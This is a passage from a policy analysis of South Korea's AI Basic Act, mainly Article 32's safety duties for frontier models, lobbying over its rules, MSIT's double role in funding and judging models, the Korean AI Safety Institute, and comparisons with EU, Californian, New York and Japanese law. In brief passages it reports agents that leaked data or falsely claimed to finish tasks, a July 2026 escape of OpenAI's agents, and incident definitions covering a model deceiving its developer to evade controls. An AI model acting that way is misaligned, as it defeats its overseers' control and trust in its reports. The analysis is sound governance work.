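| CCIA | Put all three conditions in the Decree | Done |
| CCIA | Apply the threshold to models, not systems | Not done |
| CCIA | Exclude fine-tuned models | Draft Notice covers "substantial" modifications |
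| CCIA | Review the threshold periodically | No fixed schedule, though MSIT has said it may adjust the number |
| ITIF | Remove compute from the Act and test systems after release | Not done |
| CCIA, ITIF | Allow time before enforcement | At least one year |
| BSA | Suspend Articles 31 to 36 | Duties in force, but fines and investigations generally deferred |
| BSA | Delay the Notice until the Working Group finishes | No announced decision, and no final Notice |

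These groups had the most success when they asked for time, and less when they asked MSIT to change whom Article 32 covers. The incident deadlines even became stricter between the September 2025 draft and the January Guidelines, when lobbying was most intense. In its August 2026 comments, BSA was still asking for longer deadlines and a narrower rule on companies that modify a model.

### What did Korean companies want?

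Article 32 did not concern most Korean companies. In December 2025, the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98% did not feel ready to comply with the Act, according to Lee. The survey result shows a lack of readiness, not opposition. MSIT had not yet published the final Decree or Guidelines, so it would have been odd for a small company to feel ready. It is also very unlikely that any of the 101 was about to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

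Large companies also had other priorities. The FKI sent MSIT 19 requests in October 2026, the first of which was about AI that a company builds for its own staff. It also asked for a narrower definition of generative AI, clearer rules for AI in drug research, and a fairer division of duties between developers and the companies that use their systems. The only request about Article 32 that 박동해 reports was for MSIT to finish the Notice quickly, because companies could not tell what they had to prepare.

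The FKI and the American trade groups therefore want opposite things here. Most of the FKI's members buy or adapt AI, so they want model developers to tell them more. The FKI also wants the law to require developers of high-impact AI to hand over information about risks and safeguards, which they are only asked to try to do under the present rule. BSA's members, by contrast, include some of the developers that would have to do the extra work.

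The FKI has asked for the law to treat in-house AI differently from commercial services unless the system is high-impact. This could accidentally weaken Article 32, because a frontier laboratory's unreleased model, which only its own researchers use, is also in-house AI and might not count as high-impact. If the Assembly adopted this wording, the country's most powerful model could be exempt from Article 32 along with a company's tool for summarising meetings. The Assembly could avoid this by not applying the exemption to systems that meet the conditions for Article 32.

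The lawyer Kang Ji-won pressed in the other direction at a seminar in November 2026. Kang warned that a bank might build its own AI to screen loans and argue that it owed no duties because it provides customers with loans, not AI. Kang wanted the law to rule out that argument, according to 김동원 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. If lawmakers stopped relying on the word "provide", they might also settle whether Article 32 covers models that a laboratory keeps for internal use, though neither side seems to have had frontier models in mind.

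### What did civic groups want?

Civic groups wanted a stronger law and got little of what they asked for. In an article for APC, an international network of digital-rights organisations, Byoung-il Oh complains that no lawmaker in either party fought to protect citizens from the risks of AI. Oh is president of the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, one of the four groups that reviewed the early bills. The subcommittee that reviewed the merged bill discussed it at only two meetings.

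Oh says the Act lacks, among other things, a ban on some uses of AI, rights and remedies for people harmed by AI, and adequate penalties. Oh also notes an omission closely related to Article 32, which is that the Act does not require developers of general-purpose AI to disclose information about their training data. MSIT could not have added most of these things when drafting the decree, because a decree can only fill in what the Act leaves open.

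Oh's examples are hiring software, police cameras that predict behaviour, and digital textbooks that monitor pupils. These uses of AI were already affecting people in South Korea, so they understandably came first. But Article 32 had few committed defenders as a result, because the groups most worried about harm were mainly arguing about high-impact AI, as were the companies they opposed.

The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, warned that the Decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes, according to Lee. Moving the three conditions into the Decree clarified the scope of Article 32 in one respect but did not settle what counts as "the most advanced technology" or a "serious" risk, so the commission's worry still applies. Lee also reports that civil society critics called the thresholds ineffective and the consequences for companies too weak.

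Some lawmakers have since taken up the subject. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October 2026, Lee Ju-hee of the ruling Democratic Party asked whether the government was only pressing the accelerator on AI. MSIT plans to announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

### How much of the pressure was about Article 32?

The available evidence suggests that only a small part of the pressure to change the rules concerned the safety duties for the most powerful systems. About 71% of the online inquiries to MSIT's support desk were about transparency or high-impact AI. Inquiries measure confusion more than opposition, but they show what ordinary companies found difficult.

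Lawmakers in the Assembly introduced nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안. None of the eight that 안 describes would weaken the frontier duties in Article 32. Two would relax or divide the labelling duties, and one would extend high-impact AI to software that assigns and manages workers. Others deal with training data, children, and security in public bodies. Only Kim Sung-won's bill on high-risk models deals with a subject close to Article 32's, and it would add controls. Kim Hyun's bill on AI agents would also add a safety duty.

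At the November seminar, even the specialists mostly discussed other topics, including internal AI, insurance premiums, automated investment and who pays when an agent causes an accident. 김동원's detailed report does not mention training compute.

The exceptions are CCIA's comments in 2025, ITIF's proposal to rewrite the article, and BSA's submission of August 2026, which was entirely about the Draft Notice. Counting submissions could understate these groups' influence, because a ministry might pay more attention to a group that represents OpenAI and Microsoft than to many confused start-ups. But they wanted fundamental changes and mostly got delay, so they do not seem to have had much influence over the content.

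### Should MSIT wait for the Working Group?

The Improvement Working Group has about 50 members, divided into three subgroups for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. According to 이나연's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026), each subgroup discusses the problems separately, and the full group then tries to reconcile their views. In September 2026 a smaller team, which includes the heads of the subgroups, began turning the results into draft articles. It is also looking at AI agents, robots and the bills already before the Assembly. MSIT planned to pursue the reforms in the last quarter of 2026.

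BSA wants MSIT to hold back the Notice until this work is finished. It argues that a binding rule now would pre-empt the group and make companies prepare for duties that might soon change. This is a fair point about the scope of Article 32. The Act refers to AI systems, and if the Assembly changed that to models, as BSA wants, MSIT would have to rewrite part of the Notice. By then, a developer might have organised its whole compliance programme around systems instead of models.

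The argument is much weaker for the rest of the Notice. Under almost any version of Article 32 that CCIA might propose, developers would need to look for dangerous abilities, respond to incidents and report them to the ministry. The group has already conceded that responsible companies do most of this voluntarily. If a detail changes later, the minister can amend the Notice more easily than any other binding rule under the Act.

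Waiting could also take a long time. Where the subgroups sharply disagree, the team may propose two versions of an article, leaving the hardest choices to MSIT and then to the Assembly. The Assembly passed its last amendment on 30 December 2025, and the parts that needed detailed rules took effect nearly seven months later, on 21 July 2026. If it passed the next one at the end of March 2027 with the same delay, the new rules would take effect in late October 2027. By then, developers would have been under a binding duty for 21 months without a binding explanation of what it requires.

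Meanwhile, the models would keep improving. MSIT would also struggle to enforce Article 32, because a developer could answer almost any accusation by saying the ministry had never specified what compliance involved. Companies that want certainty would suffer too, which is the FKI's complaint.

MSIT should finish the Notice now, fix the definitions that BSA rightly criticises, and add a promise to revise the scope if the Assembly changes the Act. It could give developers a few months to adapt to any revision. Few companies are likely to be in scope, so MSIT could discuss the transition with each of them.

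As of early December 2026, MSIT does not seem to have finalised the Notice, published the Working Group's proposals or announced its December safety measures. On 6 November, 박 (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that the National AI Strategy Committee had adopted a scheme to rely on the AI Basic Act before writing separate laws. This makes the Working Group's draft more important, since a stronger regime for frontier AI would now most naturally begin as an amendment to Article 32. BSA has so far got the delay it wanted, whether or not MSIT intended it.

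## What does the Act do for industry, and who runs both halves?

The government has implemented the parts of the Act that help industry faster than Article 32. By late July 2026, rules on who can get help paying for AI services were in force, while the Notice on Article 32 was still a draft. MSIT is also supporting Korean models that may cross the compute threshold, and it would then have to judge whether the safety duties apply to models it has supported.

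### What the promotion chapter provides

Chapter III begins with research support, technical standards and training data. Later articles help companies adopt AI, start businesses, find specialists and sell abroad. Others support data centres and "clusters", districts where AI firms and research facilities gather. In the introduction to its translation, CSET also mentions incentives to attract foreign AI experts.

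Most of these articles permit support but do not guarantee it. The firmest rules bind the government, as these examples from Shin & Kim's summaries of the Act and its amendment show.

| Measure | Article | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year master plan | 6 | MSIT must draw one up |
| Training data and data centres | 15, 25 | The government must have support policies, but the Act sets no sum |
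| Public purchasing | 16 | Public bodies must consider AI products first, but need not buy them |
| Help with the cost of using AI | 17-2 | National and local governments may pay all or part |
| Investment in start-ups | 18 | Ministries may use a state venture fund |
| New research institutes | 22-2 | Universities and companies may open them with the minister's permission |

A job-seeker in Busan who wants a paid AI subscription could therefore qualify for help, but could not insist on it if the city had no money for the scheme.

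The Act gives small and medium-sized firms priority for support. ITIF considers this one of the Act's flaws, arguing that South Korea needs large, flexible companies to compete abroad. It otherwise thinks highly of the promotion chapter and suggests other countries could copy it.

The money comes from yearly budgets, not from the Act, and much of it predates the Act. Gwangju invested 426.9 billion won (about $290 million) in its AI cluster over five years from 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Basic Act" Passed by National Assembly*. The city plans to spend another 900 billion won by 2029. The Act may help Gwangju attract national projects, but the city evidently didn't need it to get started, so the chapter's length is a poor guide to how much difference it makes.

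Some of the support is also for safety. Article 13 covers the safe use of AI as well as its development, and Article 30, in the chapter on trust, supports companies that want their systems tested or certified. A firm that builds tools for catching dangerous model outputs could benefit from the Act's support for industry without owing a duty under Article 32.

### What did the 2026 amendment add?

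The government promulgated the December 2025 amendment on 20 January 2026. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* that, besides adding articles on costs and research institutes, the amendment reorganised the presidential AI committee and provided for measures to prepare for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. Yoo lists these measures among the changes to institutions, not among duties on developers, though they could have included strengthening Article 32.

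The amended Decree of July fills in the details. According to Shin & Kim's summary of the draft, the people who count as vulnerable in an economy that runs on AI include disabled and older people, women returning from career breaks, job-seekers, farmers, fishers, and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. These groups can receive help with the cost of AI services, as can students at universities outside the region and people trained in science and engineering.

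The rule on public purchasing may matter more to companies. A product qualifies for priority if the Korean AI promotion association, an industry body, confirms that it uses AI, or if MSIT lists it in a Notice. Shin & Kim mention no safety test for either route. For example, a district office buying software to sort housing applications would have to consider AI products first, and the association's certificate would show only that they contained AI. The separate duties on high-impact AI might still apply to the software, but the purchasing rule would not help the office choose the safest product.

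The draft also sets conditions for opening AI research institutes and describes the state support they can receive, including research funds and equipment. It lets ministries ask the state-backed Korea Venture Investment to plan investments in AI start-ups.

Neither the amendment nor the July Decree seems to have changed Article 32. The article has the same heading in KLRI's contents lists for the original and amended Acts, though the text beneath a heading can change. The absence of the safety duties from the five items in Shin & Kim's summary is better evidence. News accounts from November 2026 also still describe the same duties and three conditions.

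### The AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028

The master plan that Article 6 requires is much more specific than the Act. The presidential council on AI strategy and MSIT published it in February 2026 as the AI Action Plan, which is meant to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries, each with a deadline. MSIT is responsible for 121 of the recommendations, and the education ministry has the next most, with 32. About four-fifths of the recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

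For Article 32, the most important item is hardware. MSIT is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced GPUs, the processors that developers use to train large models, by the end of 2028. The government had previously planned to reach that number by 2030. It intends to use some of them to train frontier models. If a single project had 10,000 of these processors, and each sustained 8 × 10^14 operations a second, it would reach the threshold after

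10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 8 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or a little under five months. A fifth of the planned hardware could therefore be enough to produce a Korean model above the compute threshold.

The plan also calls for a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026, to work on artificial general intelligence and other technologies that could change the balance of power in AI. MSIT is to arrange its funding, attract top researchers and guarantee its independence. The recommendations on the institute and GPUs include no safety conditions.

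The plan's cybersecurity tasks include safety. By the end of 2026, MSIT is to set up a system for regularly checking homegrown AI models and, with the privacy regulator, find ways to stop AI agents from malfunctioning or misusing their permissions. It is also to raise spending on new security technology, including AI and quantum security, to about 3% of the national research budget by 2030. The intelligence service leads work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse.

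The regular checks could usefully add to Article 32, since they do not depend on a model's training compute. But they appear in the same recommendation as a centre for sharing information about security threats, so they may be mainly about protecting models from hackers. That protection would not by itself prevent a model from helping a customer design a pathogen.

### The national foundation-model project

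MSIT's best-known support for large models is the national foundation-model project, a competition to produce frontier-level models with Korean technology. The ministry gives the competing teams GPUs. On 18 August 2026 it narrowed the field to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. It will choose the final two in early 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출*.

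Judging by their published figures, the teams are still well below the compute threshold, but they intend to build larger models. SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that a co-head of LG AI Research called a large increase in model size unavoidable for competing with the leading foreign models. *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지* (안, 2026) reports that MSIT plans to give the three teams more of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and is discussing with other ministries a new kind of support for top-tier models.

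Safety counted for very little in the August scores. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*, gives the breakdown out of 100 points:

- 25 points for an international set of benchmarks
- 15 points for a Korean set of benchmarks
- 35 points from outside experts
- 25 points from users, including start-up heads and members of the public.

The Korean benchmarks were worth 15 of the 100 points and covered seven areas, including safety. If the areas had equal weight, safety was worth about two points. The teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on these benchmarks, so a safer model could not gain much of a lead. By comparison, the best and worst teams differed by five points in the user scores alone.

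The project has stricter requirements for homegrown technology than for safety. The experts checked whether each model met a minimum standard of independence from foreign models, and MSIT had raised the points for independence and usefulness after the first round. 서 mentions no minimum standard for safety. A team could presumably make up for a weak safety score with a better mathematics score, but not for a model that depended too much on foreign work.

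This is partly understandable, because the project exists to produce Korean models and its current ones are much less capable than the best American systems. Still, the ministry could have set a minimum safety standard with almost no downside. The Korean AISI tested the project's models separately, but it is unclear whether a bad result could have eliminated a team.

Critics also fault the project for dropping the start-up Motif, even though Motif had the best score on the international benchmarks, 11.9 out of 25 against an average of 9.48. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential council, wants to review whether the project can still close the gap with the leading models. But Ha firmly defends the aim of building frontier models at home, and warned that export controls like June's American directive on Anthropic's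 models could return at any time.

That is a good argument for domestic capability, and it also applies to safety to some extent. A Korean institute can test a model that a Korean company built with the government's help, whatever Washington decides.

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

The Korean AISI opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. Article 12 now gives it a legal basis, and Cooley describes its task as evaluating AI risk and developing standards. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute under MSIT. The AISI, which tests models, therefore answers through ETRI to a ministry that also helps to build some models.

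It evaluated 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이나연, 2026). It tests for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and other areas of national security, and for risky behaviour by agents, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정현정, 2026).

Outsiders could learn little from this work because the list the institute published in May 2026 included the models' names and the kinds of test, but no results. The main exception was the Korean company Kakao's model Kanana, which the institute had tested with a telecommunications standards body. In June the institute published its first report with detailed figures, from a joint study with its Singaporean counterpart.

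The study tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Some looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have protected. Agents that did the task well did not reliably keep data safe, and some claimed to have finished jobs when they had not used the necessary tools. As with the hypothetical hospital agent that deletes allergy warnings, the danger came from a routine task rather than a malicious user. But the report identified the models by letter instead of name, so a hospital could not use it to avoid the worst ones.

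Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company refuses. That is a large exception because a developer with a bad result has the most reason to refuse.

#### Does it have access to the best models?

Three leading American developers made agreements with South Korea in 2026. Google DeepMind signed with MSIT in April and Anthropic did so on 18 June, while OpenAI signed directly with the institute on 17 June. According to 이나연, OpenAI and the institute will share methods for testing high-risk abilities and evaluate models together in Korean. The Anthropic agreement includes red-team tests of autonomous agents and quick sharing of information about cyber threats.

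The Korean tests are worth having because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Korean. But none of the three agreements seems to guarantee the institute access to a new model before its release. Five months later, in 김동원's interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작"* (2026), Kim said the institute still had to solve the problem of access. Kim said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, so South Korea would have to secure access through diplomacy and formal rules.

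The Anthropic agreement came six days after the American directive, whose ban on foreign nationals would have covered the institute's staff. Even a cooperative developer may not be able to give a Korean tester access if the developer's government forbids it.

#### What can it do under Article 32?

The institute has no power to approve a model or stop its release, as Kim stressed in the interview. It supplies evidence, and the company and the government decide what to do. The Act's duties for developers don't include giving the institute a model to test. MSIT could ask the institute to help it read the submissions. That would make sense, because a general civil servant would find it hard to check a risk assessment of a frontier model.

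Money and staff may limit how much the institute could help. Kim gave no budget or headcount in the interview, but said tests of agents take longer than tests of single answers and use more computing power. The institute has asked the government for a sealed facility, cut off from outside networks, where companies could test risky systems. The July escape of OpenAI's agents is a good reason to want one. Kim also thinks private firms should take over some specialised tests, because judging whether a model helps make chemical weapons takes different skills from judging whether it makes teenagers addicted.

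The institute may be more useful after something goes wrong. It hopes to open a portal in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI. On 12 November 2026, it and MSIT started a scheme in which 80 volunteers look for errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports and shares them with the companies concerned. These reports could give MSIT the grounds for suspicion it needs to open an investigation. But volunteers will probably find bad chatbot answers more often than missing risk assessments, because they cannot see a developer's internal work.

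Kim also wants rules for obtaining an AI system's logs after an accident, including accidents abroad that affect people in South Korea. Those logs would help investigators tell whether a user's bad instruction or the model's own error caused the accident. The Draft Notice does not appear to give the institute a right to them.

### Should South Korea slow down?

In September 2026, the Korean government rejected calls from several American AI executives for slower development. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote on 16 September that the country had no room to slow down, as 안 reports. Bae argued that a country still catching up is in a very different position from a leader that eases off. Bae said the government should press the accelerator on research and industrial use but also have brakes that work, and called this "speed responsibility".

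The presidential council took a similar position at a seminar on 1 October. According to 박, it wanted South Korea to build frontier models and to improve even faster at verifying and controlling them. Ha called safe frontier capability a necessity.

Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, went further at the same seminar. 서 reports his view that South Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself, and only then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with global trends. This order is worrying because self-improving AI is among the systems that developers would find hardest to control, so the safeguards should come first. His view is also hard to reconcile with the risk-management duty in Article 32. Upstage is one of the three teams that MSIT still supports.

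Choi Dae-seon, a professor at Soongsil University who runs an AI safety centre, told the seminar that existing legal categories, including those based on compute, could not adequately deal with frontier AI's growing breadth and unpredictability. The council had heard from both a supported developer who wanted safeguards to come later and an expert who thought the current ones were too weak.

Kim Myung-joo, the director of the Korean AISI, did not call for a general slowdown either. At an event MSIT co-hosted in September, Kim described real cases of criminals misusing AI, according to *"몇 명 죽어야 뉴스 나올까"* (연, 2026). In November Kim said that safety systems should keep pace with development, and that test results should help decide whether a company releases a model or restricts its dangerous functions. That is more demanding than Bae's position, because a test that can hold up a release will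 sometimes slow a developer down. Bae's brakes would also have to slow developers to work, but Article 32 gives MSIT no clear power to apply them before a release.

### Can one ministry fund a model and judge it?

Suppose that in 2028 a team from the national project trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on state GPUs and concludes that the model poses no broad and serious risk. MSIT, which would have chosen the team and supplied the hardware, would have to decide whether to accept that conclusion. If it disagreed, it would be declaring that its own flagship project could seriously endanger the public.

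Even honest officials might well give the team the benefit of the doubt in this situation. The timing could make this worse, because the ministry will pick its two national teams in early 2027, around the end of the grace period's first year. It may be celebrating Korean developers just when it should be preparing to investigate some of them.

There is already some evidence that promoting industry affects what the ministry tells the public. When MSIT released only part of the August scores, it explained that the project was meant to help Korean AI companies grow, so it had considered the effect on them as well as fairness and transparency. People in the industry also told 이나연 they thought the Korean AISI had kept its results private because publication would have exposed the gap between the leading foreign models and those in MSIT's project. This is only their interpretation, and fear of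 upsetting the foreign companies could also explain the secrecy. But one would expect a tester under a ministry that also builds models to face pressure not to expose such a gap.

One argument for the double role is that a ministry that lends out GPUs can make a good estimate of how much compute a developer has used, which a regulator usually cannot see. If MSIT lends a team 1,000 GPUs for 100 days, they can perform about 7 × 10^24 operations at the speed used earlier. The team may have other machines, so its total could be higher, but MSIT would know when to start asking questions.

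Providing support also gives the ministry a much better way to make a team cooperate than the maximum fine of 30 million won. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, those 1,000 GPUs are worth about $7.2 million, roughly 350 times the fine, and a team that ignored a safety problem could lose them. Engineers who need the ministry's help also have a reason to talk to it early, perhaps before they know whether a problem is serious.

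Both arguments apply mainly to Korean developers. MSIT does not supply Anthropic's or OpenAI's computing power, so it has less reason to protect them and much less leverage over them. But it does want their cooperation. It has worked with Google DeepMind on safety and on its programme to speed up science with AI, and if it hopes for more of this, it may not want to begin with an investigation. Being lenient with Korean teams and strict with American ones would also invite the complaints of discrimination that CCIA has already raised.

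MSIT's double role seems more dangerous when it judges a model than when it learns about one. Its knowledge and GPUs are useful only if it is willing to act on what it finds, and as far as the published criteria show, it has so far not made safety a condition of staying in the national project. Moving the judgment to the presidential council would not help much, since Ha has promised to remove obstacles facing the industry and the council helped write the Action Plan.

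An easier reform would use MSIT's conflicting roles to improve safety. MSIT could require every team that receives state GPUs to let the Korean AISI test its models before release and publish the results under the model's real name. Those companies could no longer refuse publication, as they can under Kim Myung-joo's present policy. The rule would apply to models below 10^26 FLOP as well as above it, and MSIT could write it into its next support agreements without waiting for the Notice or an amendment to the Act. The AISI would still need protection from its parent ministry. The Action Plan offers a precedent, because it promises independence to the institute that will try to build superintelligence.

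## How do other jurisdictions treat the same developers?

Apart from the teams MSIT supports, the developers most likely to come under Article 32 are American. They already have to follow safety rules in the EU and California, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Much of Article 32's value therefore depends on what it adds to these rules. Japan also passed a law to promote AI but put no comparable duties on frontier developers.

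### Five sets of rules

The EU's AI Act is a broad regulatory law with a section on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Korea similarly sets duties in law and leaves most of the methods for meeting them to non-binding guidance.

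California's SB 53 deals only with frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Lawmakers amended it to bring the two closer and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

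Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties on companies (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rules in any of the areas of general-purpose AI they examined, which suggests that Japan has nothing like Article 32. But a Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan and South Korea may differ less in practice than in law.

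The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| | South Korea | EU | California | New York | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 FLOP, most advanced technology, and risk of broad and serious effects | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | No frontier trigger |
| Main duties | Manage risk, handle incidents, submit results | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect models from attack | Follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents | Same as California, plus registration | General duty to cooperate with government policy |
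| Publication | None | Summary of training content | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as California | None |
| Incident deadline | 24 hours, in Guidelines and Draft Notice only | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| Maximum penalty | 30 million won (about $20,400), for ignoring an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
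| Penalties apply from | Late January 2027 at the earliest | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Never |

### Which models count?

Korea and California use almost the same compute threshold, but Korea's two further conditions can only exclude models. The EU's other criteria can exclude or include them. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it is just as capable.

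If a developer trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and believes that it poses no broad and serious risk, California's duties still apply. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and argue to the Commission that the model poses no such risk. In Korea, it can conclude that Article 32 does not apply without telling anyone. The EU's arrangement is better than Korea's because it can exempt a harmless model but requires the developer to persuade the Commission.

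New York will also know which companies it regulates, because from January a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to the New York State Senate's bill text. The statement covers ownership and contacts rather than safety, so it is not a licence in the usual sense. The state can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, and must publish a list of those that have, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The developers also pay the regulator's costs. Registration had opened by 17 November, when the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

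Korea's rule is broader than California's in one respect, because it has no revenue test. A new laboratory might have billions of dollars from investors but only $50 million in sales. If it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, California would require it to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but not to write a safety framework or publish risk assessments. In Korea, the laboratory would have to meet every Article 32 duty if the model met the law's other conditions.

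Korea may also count slightly more computing. The Draft Notice includes data preparation, whereas California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications. If an older model used 10^25 FLOP to write practice problems for a new model, and training the new model took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 in Korea but perhaps only 9.5 × 10^25 in California.

California has a better way of keeping its definitions current than South Korea, where MSIT has no set schedule for reviewing them. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which models they cover.

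### What must developers publish?

In California, a large developer must publish its safety framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

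These documents let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct. In New York, the attorney general can also seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. An Article 32 submission goes only to the minister, so a Korean researcher could not point out that a developer had skipped a test it promised to run.

The EU is somewhere in between. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but most of the safety material goes to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to publish shortened versions of their safety documents where this would help manage risks.

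Even California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, along with the summaries that large developers send the state about risks from models they use internally. The state will instead publish anonymised totals each year. Korea also keeps incident reports private, but it is unusual in keeping the risk assessments private as well.

Korea's secrecy matters less than it seems for a large American developer, because anyone in Korea can read the Californian documents online. It would matter much more for a Korean developer not covered by the American laws.

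### How fast must they report, and about what?

Article 55 of the EU's Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and sets no fixed number of days for reporting. The Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, gives signatories between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. BSA's comments on the Draft Notice contrast Korea's 24-hour deadline with 15 days in the EU, but that EU deadline comes from Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems.

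New York's 72-hour deadline is closer to Korea's 24 hours, and BSA does not mention it. Schwab and colleagues found an even shorter deadline, six hours, in guidelines from India's cybersecurity agency, so Korea's is strict but not extraordinary.

BSA's complaint about the final report is better supported. The Code allows a company up to 60 days after resolving an incident to submit that report, while the Draft Notice allows 15 days from the first report.

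In New York, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. BSA wants MSIT to start the period only once an incident is confirmed, but its members that are large frontier developers will have to meet New York's stricter standard anyway. MSIT could adopt that standard with little extra work for them.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California and New York cover four kinds of "critical safety incident":

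- unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

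In the hypothetical case of the hospital agent that deleted allergy warnings, California officials would have to decide whether a badly done routine task counts as a "loss of control", and they might well decide it does not. Under the Draft Notice, the developer would probably have to report the patient's reaction.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a real example of the same gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover it. This fits the law's definition, since the intrusion does not seem to have injured anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage. The Draft Notice's broader definition would probably cover it. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the Korean Act may reach further than the EU's, because conduct abroad can affect the Korean market even if nobody has put the system on sale there.

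Korea's advantage on incidents may not last, because California is developing new AI safety rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop them after alarm about rogue AI incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

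Neither the EU nor California requires developers to report near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and others that Schwab and colleagues cite. The Draft Notice has the same weakness.

### How different are the penalties?

Korea's maximum fine is tiny by comparison. California's is about 49 times as large, and New York's for a repeat violation is about 147 times as large. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be

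0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

or more than 29,000 times Korea's.

The American fines are still small for a frontier developer. A $1 million penalty is 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Of these laws, only the EU's has a fine large enough on its own to worry such a company. But New York's attorney general can sue as soon as a large developer fails to publish a required document, whereas MSIT must first order the developer to comply.

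The EU was also more selective in what it delayed than MSIT, which deferred penalties for everyone. The EU postponed rules on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027, and on high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. 이 and 남 report that it did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. A government can therefore give ordinary companies more time without giving frontier developers the same relief.

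### What would Korea add for a developer that already complies elsewhere?

Suppose a large American developer releases a new model in California, the EU and Korea in March 2027, and all three sets of rules apply to it. If the developer has signed the EU's Code, it will already have a safety framework, a detailed report on the model for the AI Office, a published summary for California and a team for serious incidents.

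Article 32 would then require the developer to submit its results to MSIT, within three months if the Guidelines' deadline still applied. It could probably produce most of the submission by rearranging and translating documents it already had. The Guidelines' quarterly updates and independent assessors might change some internal procedures but would seldom require an entirely new test.

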